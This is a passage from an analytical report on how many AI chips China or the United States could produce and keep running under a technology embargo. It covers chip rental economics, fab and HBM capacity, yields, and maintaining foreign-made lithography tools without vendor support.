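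An H100 roughly fits this description, and it rents for $2.95 an hour, about 26 times the cost of its electricity. The rent would have to fall by 96% before electricity alone made the chip not worth running. Less efficient cooling changes little. Amazon says its data centers draw 1.14 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, while the average for public clouds is 1.25. If the 1.4 kW assumes Amazon's figure, electricity at the average data center would cost about 12 cents an hour instead of 11.

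Staff, repairs, networking and the building add to the running costs, but even if the total were 50 cents an hour, an H100 would still earn almost six times that. So Kshirsagar's claim that rents had fallen almost to running costs is hard to accept. Electricity was about 5% of the $2.10 rent he quotes, so for him to be right, the other running costs would have had to be nearly $2 an hour.

His argument about limited power is stronger. Suppose a data center has 1,000 kW and a newer B200 needs 2 kW with its cooling. The owner can run about 714 H100s or 500 B200s. At the rents of late November, when a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, the H100s would bring in about $2,100 an hour and the B200s about $4,760. The difference is $23 million a year. At $50,000 each, roughly the price theCUBE Research mentions, the new chips would pay for themselves in just over a year, not counting installation. At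 September's rents they would have taken nearly three years, because a B200 rented for only $6.75 an hour then.

Three years is also a common figure for the life of an AI chip. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned research page, quotes a passage from the newsletter ChinaTalk that uses this figure in a cost comparison. ChinaTalk added that chips may last much longer, and that three years may just be when an upgrade pays off.

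Under an embargo, the owner has no B200 to use the 1.4 kW that switching off an H100 would free, so retiring the H100 would only lose its work. The threshold for keeping it running drops back to 11 cents an hour plus other running costs, and scarcity would probably make each hour of computing worth more. Owners should then retire almost no working chips, and the country would lose chips at close to the rate they fail. A country might still retire working chips if it were short of power and its own fabs made chips that do more work per watt than its old imports.

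### Where old chips fall short

A chip that is still worth running may not suit the newest models, which often need more memory than it has. At one byte per parameter (the numbers that a model learns in training), a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB. A server with eight A100s has at most 640 GB, so the owner has to split the model between two servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than inside one. Newer chips also support compact number formats that the A100 doesn't. Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each word but has to keep all of it in memory. SemiAnalysis finds that many such models run best on Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 chips, although H100s can still be the best value for training.

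In November 2025, a B200 rented for 28 cents an hour more than an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The gap had grown to $1.80 by the time Tunguz (2026) wrote about it, which he reads as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new designs. By late November 2026 it was $2.64, but the H200 still rented for $6.88 an hour, far above the price at which an owner would switch it off.

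Old chips do better with smaller models. On gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model, Ornn puts the cost of generating a million tokens (words or parts of words) at 12 cents on fully used A100s and 27 cents on H100s, because A100s are so much cheaper to rent. The gap is approximate because the two measurements used different software setups. Still, an embargoed country could design its models to fit the chips it has. Better software can also make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, according to Alpine Macro analysts quoted by Ma. However, they credit software released alongside newer chips, and an embargoed country might have to write its own.

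The largest training runs are harder to move to an ageing, mixed fleet, because the slowest chips slow down the rest, and developers prefer a single chip design. Epoch AI found only four cases in which a leading model was trained on more than one design. Those developers could choose their chips, so this doesn't prove that mixed clusters can't work. But a country with 100,000 identical chips is better placed for a large run than one with the same computing power split across ten incompatible batches, which might happen if it relied on smuggling.

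Epoch AI has also measured how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, from a design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, for the five designs from the V100 onwards that had dropped out of frontier use. It was 2.6 years for seven older designs. Epoch left out designs used for such a model in the previous seven months, so a chip still in frontier use after five years wouldn't yet count, and the true median may be higher.

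A chip design can fall behind the frontier while nearly all of its chips are still running. Epoch AI finds that new flagship chips make up most of Nvidia's installed computing power within three years of their release, so older designs soon provide only a minority of it, even if nobody scraps them. An embargoed country could keep training models as large as before on its old chips, but those models would drop out of the world's ten largest as rivals trained larger ones.

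## What existing fabs can produce without new tools

Keeping old chips running slows the decline in a country's stock but can't reverse it. Growing the stock takes new chips, which under an embargo have to come from domestic fabs. These fabs can add chips every year, but their tools limit how many. This section assumes for now that engineers can keep all of those tools working.

### From scanners to wafers

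Since a scanner has to print every layer of a chip, a fab's scanners set an upper limit on its output:

wafers a year = scanners × wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ passes per wafer

Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, and their immersion DUV scanners can't print the finest layers of an AI chip in a single pass (one trip of the wafer through the scanner). The fabs instead print each of these layers in two, three or four passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

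In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated what this allows. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese firms bought about 90 of them. Most can print at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million passes a year each. A chip of the 7 nm class, the generation that SMIC uses for AI chips, goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of these need two to four passes. That makes roughly 100 passes per wafer:

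90 × 275 × 8,760 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year

The institute's own estimate is "several million" wafers, which is plausible if fabs print the simpler layers on older scanners. With 50 immersion passes per wafer, for example, the total would be 4.3 million.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts SMIC's actual capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year. That is about a quarter of 2.2 million, even though the 90 scanners are only one year's purchases in a fleet of several hundred.

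Downtime explains part of the gap. A scanner would make 2.4 million passes a year only if it printed 275 wafers every hour, without stopping for repairs or calibration. If each scanner managed 60% of that, SMIC would need about 37 of them to make 45,000 wafers a month, so most of China's immersion scanners must be doing other work. Many print simpler chips, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, uses some to make memory.

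Scanners are also only one of many kinds of tool in a fab. After each pass the wafer needs etching, cleaning and inspection, and multi-patterning adds more rounds of etching and film deposition. A fab with spare scanners but too few etching machines can't make more wafers. The institute estimated what lithography alone would allow, while Patel and colleagues estimated what complete production lines can do. The lower figure is the better starting point for an embargoed China.

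Existing fabs have little idle capacity. SMIC's ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), so running them at full capacity would raise output by about 7%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, but this growth depends on installing more tools. They also cite reports that Huawei's own new fabs could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. In August 2026, James still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry, though a fab that serves only Huawei might not count as a foundry.

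### From wafers to working dies

A standard wafer is 300 mm across. The logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 mm² each, so about 80 fit on a wafer after allowing for the curved edge. Only some of them work, and the share that does is the *yield*. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these chips work, the wafer has about 0.26 defects per cm², and only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same line would work. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips. The newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm².

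| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Candidates per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Working dies a year from 45,000 wafers a month | About 8 million | About 27 million |

The smaller die gives more than three times as many working dies per wafer and about twice as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made its dies smaller when it began relying more on SMIC.

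The 70% figure is an assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The American Enterprise Institute reports yields as low as 20% for SMIC's next process, the 5 nm class, and costs 40–50% above TSMC's. But designers can often switch off a faulty part of a large die and use the rest, so the yields in the table may be too low for AI chips.

Even at low yields, SMIC has more than enough advanced capacity to make the logic dies Huawei wants. Huawei reportedly aims to produce 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would take 21% of SMIC's end-of-2025 advanced capacity if each wafer yielded 14 working dies, and 6% if each yielded 50.

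### The scarcest part sets the output

An AI chip also needs HBM and a packaging line, and extra logic dies can't replace either. Output depends on whichever input runs short first:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input in China. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. They estimated that China could have made more than 5 million chips if it had enough memory to match its logic capacity.

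Packaging is less likely to hold China back. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging as one of the country's strengths, although larger packages are harder to make reliably.

Huawei can produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 because most of them don't need Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 will use HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026, and another 80,000 will use HBM smuggled during the year. About 750,000 will be Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. Only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China. If the stockpile were gone and smuggling stopped, the remaining 990,000 chips would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, a little over half of Huawei's expected total for the year.

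The 950PR reads from its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM version of the same chip. The slower speed matters little when a model processes a prompt, because the chip does a lot of calculation on each piece of data, but it matters much more when the model generates the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again. Patel and colleagues consider this kind of memory unsuitable for leading language models. Even so, an embargoed country could use these chips to process prompts and save its HBM for other work.

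### How much memory China can make

Estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 vary widely. In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) expected about 7 million units, enough for 600,000 AI chips. They call the units dies, but their arithmetic works only if they mean complete stacks. Epoch AI estimated enough for 240,000 chips with four stacks each, or about a million stacks. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counts only Huawei's share. It also assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Those two timing assumptions alone cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

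News from late 2026 favours the lower estimates. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) quoted sources who said that only 20% to 30% of these chips were usable in October, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so some of the supply may not show up in estimates based on CXMT.

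Some observers consider logic a more important constraint than memory. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC itself expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Both views could be right, since a small designer may fail to get wafers while Huawei, which has better access to them, runs short of memory. But SMIC could move wafers from phone chips to AI chips, whereas China has no comparable reserve of HBM. Epoch AI says its forecasts would be upper limits if logic or packaging ran short first.

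Those forecasts start from SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. They also include output from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker.

| Year | Wafers a month for HBM at year-end | Huawei's yearly output using only Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 at CXMT | About 120,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2027 | 55,000 at CXMT | Between the 2026 and 2028 levels |
| 2028 | 100,000 at CXMT | About 1 million H100-equivalents |
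| 2030, optimistic case | 600,000 across China | 12–18 million H100-equivalents |

The optimistic case for 2030 requires China to make 2 million DRAM wafers a month (DRAM is the memory used in HBM). SemiAnalysis' figures imply about 350,000 a month for CXMT in 2026, so most of the growth would have to come from new fabs with new tools. A tool embargo would prevent that growth unless Chinese toolmakers could supply the equipment.

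CXMT could still convert existing DRAM lines to HBM. If its capacity stayed at 350,000 wafers a month and 30% went to HBM, it would make 105,000 HBM wafers a month, about the level forecast for 2028. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's 2026 capacity at only 257,000 wafers a month, which would mean 77,000 for HBM at the same percentage. With its share of that memory and the yields Epoch AI expects by 2028, Huawei could make chips equivalent to roughly 0.75 to 1 million H100s a year. If other Chinese designers used their share equally well, the national total would be about 1.1 to 1.5 million, plus any chips with slower memory.

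Reaching that level would take equipment as well as wafers. To turn DRAM into HBM, a factory etches tiny vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with metal, thins the dies and stacks them. In September 2025 CXMT hadn't yet built up the tools to convert its ordinary lines, according to Patel and colleagues. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT probably had enough equipment to expand HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A tool embargo that began now might therefore stop the growth of HBM production at between 30,000 and 55,000 wafers a month, well short of the 77,000 to 105,000 that CXMT's DRAM lines could otherwise supply. Making more HBM would also leave fewer wafers for the memory in phones, computers and ordinary servers.

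### Getting more from the same tools

The largest gains would come from better yields. If SMIC halved its defect rate from the level in the table of dies, the number of working dies per wafer would rise from 14 to 34 for the 910C and from 50 to 85 for the 950. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield on HBM3E, the same wafers would give about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much usable memory. Because yield can't exceed 100%, this growth slows and then stops. Epoch AI's forecasts already assume some improvement in memory yields, so adding the full gain to them would count some of it twice.

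A fab can also use more passes to print smaller transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per mm², and Epoch AI expects the next one to fit 137 million, about 20% more. But if the extra density took 30% more passes and scanners limited output, the fab would make 23% fewer wafers and about 7% fewer transistors in total. Making denser chips makes more sense while memory is scarce and SMIC has spare logic capacity, because each stack of HBM then serves a more powerful chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the 5 nm class before the end of the decade.

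Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking two logic dies, which doesn't need finer lithography. Its first AI chip with stacked logic isn't due until 2030. China can still import most of the specialised bonding machines this takes, but a full tool embargo would stop those imports too.

SMIC could also free capacity for AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues think this would be easy, because phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi have their chips made at TSMC and don't need SMIC. They also believe Huawei gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. A deep embargo would end all of these orders, so SMIC would face more demand for phone, network and server chips just as the country wanted more AI chips from it.

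Fabs that make older chips are a larger reserve of capacity. Many use the same immersion scanners as SMIC's advanced lines, so they could in principle switch to 7 nm-class chips. They would need suitable etching, deposition and measuring tools, and the country would have fewer of the simpler chips used in cars, appliances and power equipment. Switching would help only if there were also memory for the extra logic dies.

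Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports that Chinese fabs are already fitting their old scanners with new wafer stages (the moving tables that hold the wafer), lenses, sensors and control systems. Current rules let ASML do basic maintenance but not major upgrades, so independent engineers make the upgrades with parts from secondary markets.

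The main aim of these upgrades is better *overlay*, the accuracy with which each pattern lines up with the ones beneath it. Small errors add up in multi-patterning. For example, if each of 100 passes ruined 0.5% of the dies, 61% would survive. Cutting the loss to 0.3% per pass would raise that to 74%, or about a fifth more dies from the same wafers. The upgrades can't turn a DUV scanner into an EUV machine. Some of the parts also come from scanners dismantled abroad, and a stricter embargo would try to cut off that source.

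Domestic scanners could eventually raise this limit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China planned to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies roughly 130 in a typical year. Nobody has published the Chinese scanners' speed. If 20 of them worked half as fast as ASML's, with the same uptime and number of passes as in the SMIC calculation, they could print about 12,000 advanced wafers a month, a quarter of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. But the first machines are for testing on production lines, and many of their critical parts come from Japan. Chinese toolmakers supply more than 40% of domestic purchases in etching and deposition, but only 18% in lithography.

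### The United States: advanced logic without memory

The United States has a different bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026) reports that TSMC is making Blackwell wafers in volume in Arizona. Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on Intel's most advanced process. That is over 40,000 a month, which is similar to SMIC's advanced capacity, but on a much more advanced process than SMIC's. So far Fab 52 makes Intel's own processors rather than AI chips, and Intel doesn't expect its yields to reach the industry standard until early 2027.

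TSMC says its Arizona site produces "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. That is a small part of the company's total capacity, which TSMC's *fab capacity* puts at more than 17 million wafers a year, or 1.4 million a month, but it is a lot for AI chips alone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, mostly designs with two very large logic dies. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If 60% of them worked, the whole year's output would take about 27,000 wafers a month. Logic wouldn't be the main obstacle, though Arizona couldn't simply take over this work, because Nvidia's newest chips use a denser process than the 4 nm one in TSMC's first fab there, and other customers need wafers too.

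The missing steps come after the wafer is made. TSMC sends all the chips it makes in the United States to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem (2026) reported in July, in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, that these include the first GB300s from Arizona. No factory in the United States makes or packages HBM. Micron, an American company, makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. The layered boards that sit beneath the interposer also come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. Factories in the United States then put the finished chips into servers.

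An American industry cut off from foreign suppliers could currently make no more new Blackwells than its stored HBM allowed, because the scarcest input limits output. Packaging would probably be easier to replace than memory. Intel already does advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of Google's AI chips in 2028. Nvidia's chips use a TSMC packaging method, so moving them to Intel would probably require some redesign and testing.

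New plants should fill some of the gaps from 2028:

| Step | On American soil in 2026 | Next planned addition |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's first Arizona fab and Intel's Fab 52 | TSMC's second Arizona fab, second half of 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | Intel in New Mexico | Amkor in Arizona, early 2028, then TSMC in Arizona before 2029 |
| HBM | None | SK Hynix packaging plant in Indiana, second half of 2028 |

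The Indiana plant will package HBM, but the memory dies would presumably still come from South Korea, so the plant would not give the United States an independent supply.

The timing of an embargo also affects how much logic capacity the country has. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to start moving tools into its second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027. The second is due to begin mass production in the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). If deliveries of foreign tools stopped now, the first fab could keep working, but the second might lack essential machines and the third would be little more than a building. *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* (Tom's Hardware) describes a long-term plan for at least 100,000 wafers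 a month in Arizona, but that plan has no completion date and depends on tools that have yet to arrive.

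## Keeping foreign-built tools running without their makers

The capacity figures in the previous section hold only if every machine in a fab keeps working. The companies that built the machines, most of them foreign, normally supply the engineers, software and parts needed for this. A fab cut off from these companies would have to maintain its machines itself. Some experts think China's most important machines would fail within a year, while others think local engineers could keep them going for much longer.

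Immersion DUV scanners are the tools that matter most. ASML ships about 90% of the world's supply, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and no Chinese company makes them in volume yet. A Chinese fab that loses an etching machine can often buy a domestic one, but a lost scanner is very hard to replace.

### What servicing involves

A scanner moves the wafer and the mask back and forth at high speed and has to line up each pattern with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres. Changes in temperature and air pressure, and wear in the moving parts, push the pattern out of place, so engineers print and measure test wafers, often daily, and adjust the settings to correct it. They also stop the scanner for scheduled maintenance, when they clean the parts that touch the water, replace filters and seals, realign the stages and check the lenses and sensors. If an error persists, they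 can send the machine's logs to specialists at the maker, who may find the cause remotely, supply new software or fly in.

An etching machine removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the inside of the machine. A deposition machine coats its own walls as well as the wafer, and flakes of the coating can ruin chips. Engineers regularly clean both kinds of machine, replace worn rings and liners, and run test wafers until the results are consistent.

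A fab's own staff usually do the daily checks and routine cleaning, while the toolmakers do more of the difficult work. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and replace parts. The toolmakers also have the diagnostic software and records of faults at hundreds of other fabs.

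The parts come from many companies:

| Part | Main foreign suppliers | Possible source under an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner laser | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML) and Gigaphoton (Japan) | Beijing RSLaser |
| Scanner lens | Zeiss (Germany), ASML's only supplier | Other scanners |
| Scanner stages and sensors | ASML and its suppliers | Other scanners, independent parts dealers |
| Radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma | MKS and Advanced Energy (United States), Japanese firms | Chinese suppliers, other machines |
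| Electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer with electric charge | Mostly Japanese and American firms | Refurbished parts, Chinese suppliers |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (Britain) and Ebara (Japan) | Chinese pump makers |

Etching and deposition machines are easier to keep supplied with parts than lithography scanners. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Chris McGuire (2025) points out that toolmakers often design their machines to take components from several competing vendors. McGuire, who worked on export controls in the US government and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this a loophole because Japanese vendors can replace American ones. A scanner offers less choice because its lens and stages are matched to each other, and replacing either may require recalibrating the whole machine.

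The laser is the part most likely to run out first. It makes ultraviolet light by sending electrical discharges through a gas that contains fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes, so engineers have to replace the laser's discharge chambers after a certain number of pulses, typically tens of billions. A laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second for a third of the year makes:

6,000 × 31.5 million seconds ÷ 3 ≈ 63 billion pulses a year

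A set of chambers rated for 40 billion pulses would last less than eight months at that pace. The laser also uses up gas, which a fab can store with its other process materials.

### Switching tools off from a distance

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. This is weak evidence that ASML could shut down its machines in China, because China has no EUV machines and the report didn't cover immersion scanners.

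Even without a hidden switch, a maker can do much of the same damage by withholding software, ending remote diagnosis or refusing to renew licences, as could happen with the GPU licences at Lablup's cluster. A fab can guard against remote commands by disconnecting its scanners from outside networks. It would lose remote diagnosis, but an embargo on servicing would end that anyway. Disconnecting wouldn't help if a machine's software blocked replacement parts that the maker hadn't approved. Local engineers would then have to break the software lock or fit a part that the machine already recognised.

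The United States is more exposed to a remote shutdown than China, because TSMC and Intel both use EUV machines in Arizona. An EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and makes its light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Some of the tin settles on a mirror that engineers have to clean or replace, so a missed service would probably cause problems sooner than on an immersion scanner. If the United States were cut off from its suppliers, it would still have domestic makers of many etching, deposition and inspection machines, and Cymer, which builds light sources, including those for EUV. But it would depend on Germany and the Netherlands for mirrors and many other parts.

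### Would China's scanners fail within a year?

The claim that China's immersion scanners would "significantly degrade" in just a year without ASML's maintenance comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (CNAS, 2025). The article, by researchers at two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Heritage Foundation, bases this on one unnamed expert in chip manufacturing, who said that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months.

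Other publications have since repeated the claim or made similar ones, but they add little evidence. The American Enterprise Institute says the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, but cites only the CNAS article. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who expect the affected tools to be inoperable within a year, which goes further than CNAS. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its scanners running without ASML, but he doesn't say how long they would last.

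Scanners are due for service every six months, but they don't necessarily fail if they miss one. A scanner that missed two services might drift, slow down or stop, depending on which maintenance jobs were skipped. CNAS says regular servicing can extend a scanner's life to 30 years, so most of its parts must last far longer than six months or be replaceable.

A more important question is whether anyone else can service the tools. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and that toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the companies left, these engineers would stay in the country with their experience of the machines, and fabs could hire them at higher salaries.

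Local engineers might not be able to do everything they did before, because they would lose access to new software and to the specialists ASML sends in from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some jobs. CNAS adds that China has a limited number of highly skilled lithography engineers. Those repairing old ASML scanners would be unavailable to help build Chinese ones.

The independent engineers who upgrade China's older scanners already do more than maintenance. People who can replace a wafer stage and get the machine to print accurately again can presumably handle much of a six-monthly service. But they rely on parts that other people have already made.

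Lasers are the best reason to take the one-year claim seriously. If chambers last about eight months and nobody can replace them, most scanners would stop within a year, however good the local engineers were. Fabs could postpone this by using stored chambers, rebuilding worn ones or buying lasers from Beijing RSLaser. It isn't clear how many lasers RSLaser can make for immersion scanners, or how well they would work in ASML's machines.

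A servicing ban might not cover lasers, because Cymer and Gigaphoton supply them separately. ChinaTalk considers the proposed American law too vague to settle whether it does, and expects the administration to enforce only the minimum. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), an April version of the bill, lists deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers among the parts that officials should consider controlling. Washington can restrict Cymer directly because it is an American company, but restricting Gigaphoton would take Japan's cooperation or a claim of American authority over Japanese goods.

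Fabs would also lose output before any scanner stopped. In the previous section's example, each of 100 passes ruined 0.5% of the dies and 61% survived. If poorer calibration raised the loss to 0.8% per pass, only 45% would survive, and the fab would make about a quarter fewer good dies from the same number of wafers. It could limit this loss by using its most accurate scanners for the finest layers and the others for simpler ones.

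### Stripping and storing parts

Engineers can strip broken scanners for parts, just as they can with servers. Suppose a country has 100 identical scanners, each with four essential parts that nobody can buy, and 5% of each kind of part fail every year. If engineers never move parts between machines, a scanner survives the year only if all four parts do:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The country would lose about 19 scanners in the first year. If engineers can move parts freely between scanners, 95 of each part would still work after that year's failures, enough for 95 complete scanners.

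| Working scanners after | Parts stay where they are | Parts move freely |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 81 | 95 |
| Two years | 66 | 90 |
| Three years | 54 | 86 |
| Five years | 36 | 77 |

Real fleets would fall between the two columns. ASML has sold several generations of immersion scanner, and parts from one may not fit another. Some parts would break during removal, and every swap would take engineers away from other work. Competing companies own the scanners, so the government might have to force them to share.

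Stripping works much less well for parts that all wear out on a schedule. Take the same 100 scanners and suppose their laser chambers are, on average, halfway through a life of 40 billion pulses. Together they have 2,000 billion pulses left, and each scanner uses 63 billion a year:

2,000 ÷ 63 ≈ 32 scanner-years

The country could run all 100 scanners for about four months, or 32 of them for a year. Moving chambers between scanners changes which ones run, but not the total work they can do. A long cut-off would therefore require stored or domestically made lasers, while stripping scanners could supply most of the parts that rarely fail.

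China's fleet would need a large but manageable number of chambers. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs at more than 300. At the rate above, 300 immersion scanners would need about 470 sets of chambers a year, or roughly 2,400 over five years.

Chinese firms could afford to stockpile spare parts. IO+ puts ASML's usual service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If that is a yearly figure, five years of service would cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion at current prices, including labour and software as well as parts. By comparison, Chinese firms spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest foreign toolmakers, according to CNAS. Fabs would find it harder to get that many parts from makers with only enough capacity for normal demand, and to predict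 which parts would fail. Some seals, electronics and coatings also deteriorate in storage.

China also has many more scanners than it needs for AI chips. SMIC would need about 37 fast scanners for all its advanced wafers at the end of 2025, by the calculation in the previous section, and CXMT needs others for memory. If AI chips required 100 scanners in total, a fleet of 300 could lose 200 before AI production had to fall, provided the remaining ones were accurate enough. But the country would then have almost no immersion scanners left for the chips in its cars, phones and factories.

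### What happened when makers withdrew

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory maker, came closest to collapse. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it without a licence, fearing that it would soon produce enough memory to threaten American memory suppliers. Micron had earlier accused it of stealing memory technology. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese company developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work. In early 2019 press reports predicted that Jinhua's trial production would stop within weeks. Jinhua failed to become a major memory maker, and McGuire says it nearly went out of business.

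However, Jinhua's plant was new and had never made chips in volume. It simultaneously lost the company developing its process and the engineers setting up its machines. A fab that has run the same process for years has its own recipes, trained staff and spare parts. Jinhua's experience therefore applies more to unfinished fabs, such as TSMC's third Arizona fab, than to SMIC's working production lines.

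In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced fabs in China. American toolmakers halted visits and remote maintenance at these fabs. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that they had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, and had withdrawn staff. A widely shared social media post claimed that the rules had reduced China's chip industry to zero overnight. In December, after Washington added YMTC to its trade blacklist, TrendForce said the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

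YMTC cut jobs but stayed in business. Early in 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found that YMTC was selling flash memory with about 270 active layers, up from 232 in its previous generation. SMIC was making a 7 nm-class processor for Huawei's phones by August 2023, and by the end of 2025 it could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month. CXMT also expanded and has since begun making high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

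SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, is the most informative of these cases. McGuire describes it as completely cut off from American technology. A modern fab normally has many American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, so SMIC South has presumably kept such machines running without their makers since 2022. That makes a general breakdown of these types of tool unlikely within a year of losing their makers' support.

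But ASML and Tokyo Electron went on servicing their own machines in Chinese fabs, which McGuire thinks helped SMIC South to expand and improve its yields. Chinese fabs could also buy new machines instead of repairing old ones. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms couldn't sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Until December 2024, a loophole let foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers sell some equipment to blacklisted fabs. SMIC Beijing and YMTC were among the 30 largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in these years.

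CXMT's growth is even weaker evidence of how a chipmaker would fare without service from its toolmakers. The October 2022 rule on American staff covers CXMT, but as of November 2025 the United States hadn't put the company on the blacklist, and McGuire says that omission makes the controls on equipment and support much harder to enforce. None of these companies has published how often its American machines break down. So these cases don't show how quickly an immersion scanner would fail without ASML's support.

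Russian airlines lost their main suppliers' help after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Western governments banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia and Boeing and Airbus ended their technical support. In August 2022, Reuters reported that the Russian government had advised airlines to strip some aircraft for parts so that the rest could keep flying until at least 2025. Aeroflot, the largest airline, had already begun doing so.

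The number of passengers on Russian airlines fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, then recovered to about 112 million in 2024. Airlines managed this partly by stripping parts from other aircraft and partly by importing them. Reuters found in 2023 that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in just over a year, many through intermediaries in other countries. Engines were harder to maintain. The newspaper Kommersant reported in 2024 that about half of Russia's 66 newest narrow-body Airbus jets were out of use, mainly because airlines couldn't get their American engines repaired, while older aircraft with more common engines kept flying.

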